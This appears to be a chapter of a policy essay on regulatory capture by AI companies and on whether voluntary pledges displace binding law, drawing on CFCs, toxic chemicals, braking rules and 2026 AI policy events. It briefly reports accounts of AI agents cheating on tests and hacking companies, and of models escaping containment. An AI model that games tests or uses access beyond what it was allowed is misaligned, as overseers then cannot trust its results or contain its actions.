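A company's interest can coincide with the public's, as it did with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, spent years disputing the science and opposing regulation, but it promised to stop production if the evidence showed a danger to health.

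In 1986 DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988, days after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty still required only a reduction, so DuPont committed to a full phase-out before governments agreed to one in 1990.

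DuPont also stood to make money. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more, but few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the company's support for a ban as a regulatory strategy.

Even if profit was DuPont's main reason, the phase-out doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because policy moved towards the public interest. The ozone layer is now recovering. But a company can be right that a rule is necessary and still favor the version that suits its products, and DuPont's interest may have done some harm in the choice of substitutes. Many of the replacement gases that DuPont and other companies sold turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

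University and government scientists could measure the ozone layer without relying on DuPont. But much of the evidence about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that build them, so legislators will find it harder to confirm that the rule a developer prefers also serves the public.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

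These numbers reflect what well-placed people believed and do not establish that any particular rule changed as a result. But the experts mainly feared corrosive capture, while the public argument about AI companies is often about entry barriers.

About a thousand people and organizations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the companies that build the models had separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to be heard. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested that one draft made it voluntary to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

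Drafters have a good reason to meet the companies, which must apply the code and know how their models work. The companies also didn't all like the result, since Meta refused to sign it. To prove capture, an investigator would have to compare successive drafts and find changes that followed a company's request and left the public worse off.

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies invite written comments before they make rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether businesses gain influence by swamping regulators with technical material, an older meaning of information capture. The study covers 2,664 substantial comments that ten agencies received in 40 consultations on AI, and uses an AI model to extract the sources each commenter cited.

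In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work at similar rates, and 38 organizations of all kinds accounted for 55% of the self-citations.

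The result is evidence against one theory of capture, but not against others. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters cited and did not examine whether agencies followed the commenters' advice. They also note that the AI industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Companies that can speak directly to senior officials have less need to write well-sourced comments.

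Sparse citations may even be consistent with the kind of information capture in which only one company knows what is feasible. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or their own authority. A developer can tell an agency what its engineers can and cannot do without citing anyone, and the agency may have no way to check.

### The charge that leading companies want too much law

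David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, is the most prominent person to accuse Anthropic of using regulation against competitors. In October 2025 he said the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. He argued that labeling these models as products of intellectual property theft would frighten American companies away from them, and mentioned Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American start-ups that had built on a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

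In reply to the 2025 accusation, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers. The exemption is a good answer for SB 53. The point about customers is weaker, because it doesn't cover start-ups that offer a cheaper alternative to Claude rather than buying access to it. Sacks's complaint about downloadable models is harder to dismiss on economic grounds. Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the weights private, so restrictions on open models would do it little harm and could remove low-priced competitors. That gives the company a motive to support such restrictions, but there could also be good security reasons for them.

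Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, makes a similar argument from Anthropic's finances. In her view, the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. This too is an argument about motive, and it would apply to any company with expensive models and cheaper rivals, whatever law the company supported.

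In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them". Cohere has its own interest in lighter rules, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues rated. But who writes the rules is a fair question, and people who want strict regulation ask it too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, then warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

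### The charge that they want too little

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates criticized the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and as large as the catastrophes that the state laws define. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

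*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluator. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

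Both bills would require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, with no license and no minimum standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

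Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. He still concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legislative language because congressional offices had asked for this. He added that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's proposals on slowing down were too new to include. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company circulates what it is asking for and not its ideal law, but he thinks offering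 such weak terms as a starting point was itself a bad sign.

The leak is unusually good evidence of what a company did, since Anthropic wrote the text and gave it to legislators. It does not fully establish capture, because Congress has not adopted the draft and so policy has not shifted. Parts of the draft could also plausibly be justified as serving the public. An official who can ban a model without a judge's approval could use that power to punish a company for political reasons, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend one of its models four months earlier. It is much harder to see how the public would gain from evaluators who certify themselves, or from a department that can never tighten the standards.

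Critics thus accuse the same company of wanting both too much law and too little. Both charges could be true, because they concern different rules. A developer could support expensive duties that small competitors cannot afford and also oppose any power to stop its own models. Carpenter and Moss would call the first entry-barrier capture and the second corrosive capture. Criticism from both sides also does not show that a company has found a sensible middle. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Anthropic's latest proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside the company.

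### Standards bodies that the industry pays for

Gomez's question about who writes the rules will matter more if the leading companies set up their own regulator. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organization to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Hassabis thought most of the money would have to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

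The comparison with FINRA is reassuring only if the new body copies its safeguards. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and it can fine them or bar them from the industry. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's board also has more public representatives than industry ones. If AI companies adopted the funding model without the federal supervision, the new body would be a trade association that does technical testing.

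Google has proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which Pielemeier and colleagues describe as a body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Google presents this as an alternative to letting officials decide whether to block a release. The yearly audits that Google favors would at first mainly check whether a developer had followed its own stated process.

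Google's plan would give companies more predictable treatment, which would also help small developers without political connections. But a developer would vouch for its own model, and the auditor would at first measure the company against its own rules. This could lock in current practice unless FARO gained the power to set stricter standards and used it.

Companies can also use a standards body to block competitors. In 1980, a private association voted on whether its electrical code, which many American states turned into law, should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, as well as steel. The association's technical panel supported the proposal, but any member could vote at the annual meeting. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*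 (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, a steel conduit producer, immunity from antitrust law.

*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter from environmental, human rights and other groups, proposes safeguards against this kind of control. The signatories had mainly climate standards in mind, but several of their ten principles would suit an AI body:

- It publishes who funds it, how much they give and on what conditions.
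- No single interest dominates, and companies have no part in choosing the members who represent other groups.
- It explains how it dealt with each side's comments, including those it rejected.
- Staff wait for a set period before moving between the body and the companies it regulates.
- Assessors don't sell other services to the companies they assess.
- Standards require companies to keep improving, so that a pass does not simply confirm the status quo.

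Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instead that the government authorize several private organizations to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competition among certifiers would make it harder for three large companies to control entry to the market. But developers could also shop for the easiest certificate, which is the danger Bullock sees in Anthropic's draft. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the plan depends on the government being willing to withdraw a lax certifier's authority.

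### Signs of capture and of good faith

Outsiders can rarely prove a company's intent, but they can examine the rule it supports. The rule's treatment of small competitors is the easiest thing to check. A company that wants to keep others out would prefer duties that apply to everyone, so supporting a high revenue threshold counts in its favor. For a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, the duty in the earlier example would cost $10 million, or 2% of revenue, which is a burden but unlikely to put it out of business.

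A threshold based only on computing power gives less protection. As Ball points out, frontier levels of computing power soon become ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually reach smaller firms that may not be able to comply. A generous exemption for small firms may also owe more to politics than to the leading company's good faith. Stigler found that small firms often do well in the political process. Under one American oil program, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

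A rule's exemptions don't reveal corrosive capture, so it also helps to compare the rule with what the company already does. SB 53 largely matched Anthropic's existing practice, so endorsing it committed the company to little new. The independent audits in the Illinois bill went beyond what either Anthropic or OpenAI was doing when they backed it, so their support is better evidence of good faith. A rule that only matches the leader's practice can still improve other companies' conduct. It becomes suspicious when the leader also wants the rule to be a ceiling, for example by having it override stricter state laws or deny the regulator any power to raise the standard.

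When a rule creates a new body, its membership matters more than its stated purpose. If the founding companies hold most of the seats on its board, or choose the members who are supposed to represent the public, the board will have trouble asking more of those companies than they want to give. Cohere's accusation of a cartel would be much weaker if smaller developers and independent experts could outvote the three founding companies.

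A company's support for a rule is most convincing when the rule would hurt it more than its competitors. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one may be an example. The wait would hurt Anthropic most when it had the strongest model, because competitors could use the time to catch up. If Anthropic were behind, the wait would hold back the leader instead, so Anthropic's support would be less convincing.

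Few companies will often support rules that cost them money, and failing to do so proves little. DuPont, for example, profited from the CFC ban it supported, but the ban was necessary. A fair assessment should also count what early adopters have already spent, since a law may cost a company nothing when it passes because the company has been paying for the precaution for years. Legislators who doubt a company's motives can ask it to name a requirement that it supports but does not yet meet, and to say what meeting it would cost.

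## Whether early adoption takes the place of law

Voluntary measures displace law if they make binding law less likely, later or weaker. Companies that want less regulation can lobby for a weak law, or use voluntary measures to make a law seem unnecessary. The measures may have that effect even if no company intends it, because voters and legislators who see companies acting may turn to other problems. When law is displaced, the public can lose, because a law also binds companies that never promised anything, and it still applies when a promise becomes inconvenient.

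### Doing just enough to stop a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; final version 2000) models the displacement of law by voluntary action, using pollution as the example. In the model, companies first choose how much pollution to prevent voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, and if it does, both sides lobby. The companies then make and sell their products under whatever rule results. Campaigning takes effort and money, since people have to find out what the pollution does to them, agree on a demand and pay for lobbying.

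Suppose a law would prevent 100 units of harm, and campaigning for it would cost the public the equivalent of 40 units. Winning the law would leave the public 60 units better off. If the companies commit to preventing 60 units voluntarily, the law would prevent only 40 more, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public is as well off as it would have been after campaigning for and winning the law, and the companies avoid paying to prevent the other 40 units or to lobby against the law.

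In the full model, the public can even gain from early action. Once companies have irrevocably cut some of their pollution, a campaign for a law would concern only the rest. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the law would then bring about a larger total cut in pollution, and the public would spend less on lobbying for it. Companies therefore have to offer larger voluntary cuts to prevent a campaign.

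Suppose that each unit of voluntary prevention adds 0.1 to the total that a law would achieve and lowers the cost of the campaign by 0.1. The companies now have to prevent 75 units. A law would raise the total to 107.5 at a cost of 32.5, which would also leave the public with 75. That is 15 more than if the companies had done nothing and the public had campaigned.

The table shows the same calculation for other campaign costs, assuming that the companies refuse to do more than the 100 units the law would have required.

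| Cost of a campaign if companies have done nothing | Voluntary prevention needed to stop it | What the companies do | Public's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| 40 | 75 | Prevent 75 | 75 |
| 20 | 100 | Prevent 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 105 | Fight the law and lose | 84 |

As campaigns get cheaper, companies do more to prevent them, until prevention would cost them more than the law would. At that point the public can lose, as it does here when the cost of campaigning falls from 20 to 16. Maxwell and colleagues therefore advise governments not to subsidize consumer groups automatically. But the public loses only around the point where companies stop trying to prevent a campaign. If campaigning cost nothing, the public in this example would get the full 100.

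The public's gain depends on several conditions:

- The companies cannot undo their voluntary measures, for example because they have built them into a factory.
- The companies are identical, so none of them can use a rule to hurt the others.
- A precaution costs the same whether a company chooses it or the law requires it.
- Lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

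Frontier AI clearly fails the first condition, since a developer can rewrite a safety framework in weeks. Suppose the companies in the simple example promise to prevent 60 units but prevent only 30. The public has given up a law worth 60 after costs and received half as much. It could start a new campaign, which would gain 70 units at a cost of 40, but only if people notice the shortfall. The new campaign might also cost more, because supporters and legislators have turned to other subjects. If it costs 75, it is no longer worthwhile, and the public is left with 30.

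Maxwell and colleagues also compare self-regulation with the law that the public would have won, which may itself be a poor one. In their model, lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, partly because each person leaves the campaigning to others, and self-regulation can end up even further from the best outcome. A catastrophe might affect millions of people who have never followed AI policy. They would be hard to organize, so the model predicts that companies could prevent a campaign by doing fairly little.

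### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory using data on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. A 1986 law required companies to report their releases, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. Campaigning then became cheaper for environmental groups because they no longer had to collect this information themselves.

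The researchers measured the threat of regulation by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They compared states over six years, controlling for income, population and other differences. For each additional member per thousand residents, releases per dollar of output were lower by about 5% of the average. Innes and Sam (2008) later studied the 33/50 program, in which more than 1,200 firms pledged to cut the same chemicals, and found that firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with more environmentalists.

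These results support the prediction that companies do more when they fear a law. They don't show that the voluntary cuts prevented a law, because neither finding concerns what legislators did afterwards. Investors' reactions to the published figures may also have led companies to make cuts. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study which found that companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their releases more than others in their industry.

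Some voluntary programs do not take the place of law. In the 1990s, the American government's climate programs attracted companies by offering modest benefits, such as information about energy efficiency, when there was no serious threat of regulation. Anyone who argues that a voluntary measure displaced a law must therefore first show that a law was likely.

Even a genuine voluntary effort may come late. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models the conflict between companies, activists and a regulator over time. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. One reason is that each side may wait, hoping the other will act first, and a regulator that expects companies to restrain themselves can avoid the work of writing a rule.

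Whether voluntary restraint helps companies or activists depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts companies. With one, they restrain themselves to head off public regulation, and the effects are reversed. By this reasoning, a voluntary measure should worry supporters of regulation more in California, where a law is a realistic prospect, than in a state whose legislature has no interest in AI. Delaying a rule is also more harmful in AI than in most industries, because models may become far more capable during a two-year delay.

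### How voters, activists and officials respond

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz surveyed voters, environmental activists and government officials to ask whether voluntary action would change their minds about a law. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and people who had signed a petition on climate change.

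Participants first said whether they supported a strict environmental law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then considered voluntary measures that were either demanding or modest, and that either all companies or only half of them took part in. For packaging, the demanding measure was to use at least 70% recycled plastic, and the modest one was to use at least 30%. Participants then said again whether they wanted the law. The other five topics were bluefin tuna, fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides and wind turbines.

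Malhotra (2019) summarized the results using simulated contests between supporters and opponents of regulation.

| Voluntary measures | How often supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Modest, all companies | 16% |
| Demanding, all companies | 4% |
| Either kind, half the companies | Slightly less often than with none |

The number of companies that acted mattered much more than how much each one did. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" (greenwashing means looking environmentally responsible without doing much). Some of the modest measures were very small. In one version, carmakers promised at least 40 miles per gallon for every new car by 2020, when federal rules already required a combined average of about 38 to 39 (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018, supporting information).

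The experiments probably overstate the effect on a real campaign. Participants were asked to suppose that companies had acted, and nobody argued that the companies might break their word. Most of the proposed laws were outright bans, so some participants may have sensibly decided that a milder measure was enough. A drop in survey support also doesn't mean that legislators would abandon a bill.

Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) suggest that an announcement of voluntary action by companies can increase public support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. The studies tested two rival hypotheses. After companies change their practices, people might want a law less because the problem seems under control, or they might want it more because the change convinces them that there is a problem.

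The two sets of findings may be compatible. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had already started doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go much further. If that explains the different results, a developer that commissions audits early could make an audit law more popular while making people less interested in a law that lets the government block dangerous models.

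No comparable experiment has settled the question for AI. The closest is a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, participants chose between pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They preferred safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but government authority over self-regulation by only about 3.

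People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred regulation by government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies. In every country, most people wanted AI to be regulated in some way, and on average they rated even their less preferred options favorably.

A weak preference for government suggests that some voters might accept a voluntary arrangement that seemed to make AI safe. But the survey didn't test whether people would still want a law after learning that companies had already acted. Researchers could test this by describing a real pledge to a random half of the participants, then asking everyone about a bill on the same subject.

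### From the 2023 commitments to federal preemption

The Biden administration presented the 2023 commitments as a way to make progress while it prepared regulation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action" and working with companies "to take steps now". The commitments did not stop the administration from acting, since President Biden signed his executive order on AI seven weeks later. Congress passed no law on frontier models, but it had not been close to passing one before the companies signed.

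The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September signatories, repeats the July clause under which the promises last until regulation covers the same issues. The clause treats the promises as a temporary measure until law takes over, but it sets no deadline for regulation, so they could last indefinitely. It also doesn't specify how strict the regulation must be. A company could argue that a law requiring it only to describe its security has ended its promise to keep model weights secure.

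In 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept the EU code or a federal agreement in place of the state's own requirements. State law would have remained in force, but companies that signed either one would have followed its terms instead of the state's. The effect of such a request depends on what the companies sign. The EU code is public, covers more risks than California's law and is backed by a regulator, so accepting it would probably not lower the standard. But a company and an agency could negotiate a federal agreement in private, and a later administration could weaken it. A state can guard against this by setting conditions, as Illinois did when it insisted that any substitute federal rule also require audits.

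In its "reverse federalism" campaign, OpenAI supports matching state laws. These laws are binding, unlike company promises, but they may take the place of stricter laws if every state copies the first modest one and companies oppose anything beyond it. CSIS notes that governments also weigh innovation and economic competition, so the laws might have stayed modest even without OpenAI's campaign.

Federal preemption could remove state laws altogether. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state laws. He considers a patchwork of rules costly, confusing and self-defeating.

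Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts federal preemption of state laws only if Congress first enacts strong minimum protections, and only for the particular functions Congress has taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. The group would allow private organizations to check developers, but the government would have to approve those organizations and keep the power to act if they failed.

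When Congress overrides state AI laws matters as much as what the federal law says. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a federal system would need evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Congress can override state laws with one sentence, but putting that system in place will take years. If Congress overrides the state laws first, companies' voluntary commitments may be the main protection until the federal system is ready. A company that cites its own commitments as a reason to override state law early would be helping to create that gap in legal protection.

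### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

By September 2026, a law was a realistic prospect. Three states had passed frontier AI laws, and members of Congress had introduced a federal bill. On September 3, the lead sponsors of the state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which described reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as "a warning shot to us all".

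On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports that the companies promised audits, board-level reviews, and enough power for the staff who oversee their models to stop those models from hacking into other systems. Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

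The companies' promises had no enforcement mechanism. President Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" and argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier legislative proposals, and that agreement in Congress was "elusive".

Londono calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for seeing it as positive is speed. Six competitors agreed to outside audits while Congress was deadlocked, and they can revise the details as they learn what works. Londono also supports a preemptive federal statute, so someone can welcome the commitment without wanting it to replace all law.

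*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers.

Recent events support the critics' doubts about internal controls. Duball notes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. A board committee might have learned of those concerns, but only if the company's reports had included them. An outside auditor with access to staff would be more useful, so the promise of audits is the most valuable part of the pledge.

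The evidence that the commitment displaced a federal law is weak. Duball calls it a stopgap for legislation that Trump already opposed and on which Congress was already deadlocked. Congress would probably have passed nothing that autumn even without the commitment, but the commitment gave opponents of a law something to cite. The signing also looked like the broad participation that had the largest effect in Malhotra's experiments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one", although no Chinese developer had signed, nor had Microsoft or Amazon.

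The pledge did not stop work on binding rules elsewhere. Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill in October, and New York opened its registration portal and created an enforcement unit in November. Companies also made new pledges. Several developers signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December. According to LaCasse, the principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and a nonprofit called the Ditchley Foundation drafted them. Each new pledge can add something useful, but a series of them may also lead voters to think that someone is already overseeing the companies.

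### When law came anyway

Voluntary practice has often come before a law instead of preventing it. Safety frameworks are the clearest example in AI, because legislators in California and New York cited the companies' frameworks when they made them compulsory. The table compares this case with three from other industries.

| Voluntary measure | Who took part | What happened to the law |
|---|---|---|
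| Film ratings, from 1968 | The major American studios | Congress never created a national ratings system |
| Limits on sales of flavored e-cigarettes, 2018 | Juul, the market leader | Federal regulators moved against most flavored cartridges in 2020 |
| Automatic emergency braking, 2016 | 20 carmakers with over 99% of the American market | Regulators issued a stricter binding rule in 2024 |
| AI safety frameworks, from 2023 | Three developers before the Seoul summit, 12 of the 20 signatories later | California, New York and Illinois made frameworks compulsory |

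Malhotra gives film ratings and Juul as examples of companies going beyond the law. Juul stopped selling most of its flavors in shops, which he interprets as an attempt to avoid a ban. The attempt failed within about 14 months. Other companies still sold flavored products and teenage vaping was rising, so regulators could easily see that Juul's restraint had not solved the problem.

Film ratings fit the theory better, because all the major studios took part and no national law followed. But the US Constitution's protection of free speech would have made such a law hard to defend in court, so the ratings may be only part of the reason there isn't one.

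Automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself to avoid a crash, shows how a voluntary measure can introduce a safety feature sooner but also delay a binding rule. In 2016 carmakers promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, about three years sooner than federal regulators expected to achieve with a binding rule. The carmakers largely kept their promise. In 2017 the regulators rejected a petition from consumer groups for a binding rule, partly because of that promise.

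Congress ordered a rule anyway in 2021. The rule regulators issued in 2024 was much more demanding than the promise. It required cars, by September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The promise therefore put a basic version of the technology on the road sooner but probably delayed the stronger one. This is close to the trade-off Egorov and Harstad describe.

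Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since they were chosen after their outcomes were known. They do fit the experimental finding that participation by nearly a whole industry makes people less interested in a law. They also suggest that law follows anyway when voluntary action leaves a visible problem, as Juul's restraint did, or leaves out many companies, as the first AI frameworks did. In both cases, supporters of a law could easily explain what voluntary action had failed to do.

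### How a company can avoid displacing law

A company that adopts a rule early can support a specific bill that would make the rule binding. Legislators then know which duties the company accepts, whereas a general statement in favor of regulation commits it to nothing. In the simple version of the earlier example, the public must spend 40 units of effort to win a law that prevents 100 units of harm. If the company's support reduces that effort to 10 units, voluntary measures would have to prevent 90 units of harm to make the campaign pointless.

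Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a proposal to the public. A developer could give them more evidence by testifying about what the practice costs and, above all, what it fails to achieve. A company that publishes only its successes may give the impression that nothing more needs to be done.

Opposing the rule has the reverse effect. If a company lobbies against the law and raises the public's cost from 40 to 70, it can avert a campaign with measures that prevent only 30 units. Following a rule while opposing the law that would require it is therefore the cheapest way to displace the law. A company that wants to avoid this should not fund campaigns against the rule it follows. It should also ask its trade associations to stay neutral, or publicly disagree with them.

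The money can also come from a company's leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a main backer of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. The act's central requirement was to publish a safety framework, which OpenAI already did. Legislators could reasonably ask whether the company wanted the practice to remain voluntary, although Brockman was free to spend his own money and people can support a practice but object to the details of a law.

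An expiry date can keep a temporary pledge from permanently taking the place of law. The 2023 commitments last until regulation takes effect, which gives nobody a reason to pass it quickly. A company could instead tell the government that its pledge will expire at the end of 2027 and that it will then report publicly on whether a law is still needed. Legislators could then no longer assume that the pledge would continue indefinitely.

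The company should let the pledge expire but keep the precaution. A developer that has found dangerous weaknesses by testing its models would be wrong to stop testing because Congress missed a deadline. It could keep testing but withdraw from any arrangement that presents the tests as a replacement for law.

Finally, a company can decline exemptions for firms that have signed a pledge. If it already does what the law would require, it loses little by submitting to the law as well. It can still reasonably ask not to file the same report twice when another rule already requires it, provided that rule is at least as strict, a public authority enforces it, and the state can end the arrangement if the rule becomes weaker. A private pledge such as the Joint Commitment would not qualify, because no public authority enforces it.

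None of these steps guarantees a law, and companies cannot control how voters react to good news. The toxic-release figures suggest that better public information would help most. Once people could see what each factory released, they no longer had to rely on the companies' accounts or pay to investigate. Malhotra likewise recommends that outside bodies audit voluntary programs and tell the public what they find. A developer that publishes an auditor's full criticisms makes it easier for the public to campaign for stricter rules, including some the developer may not welcome.
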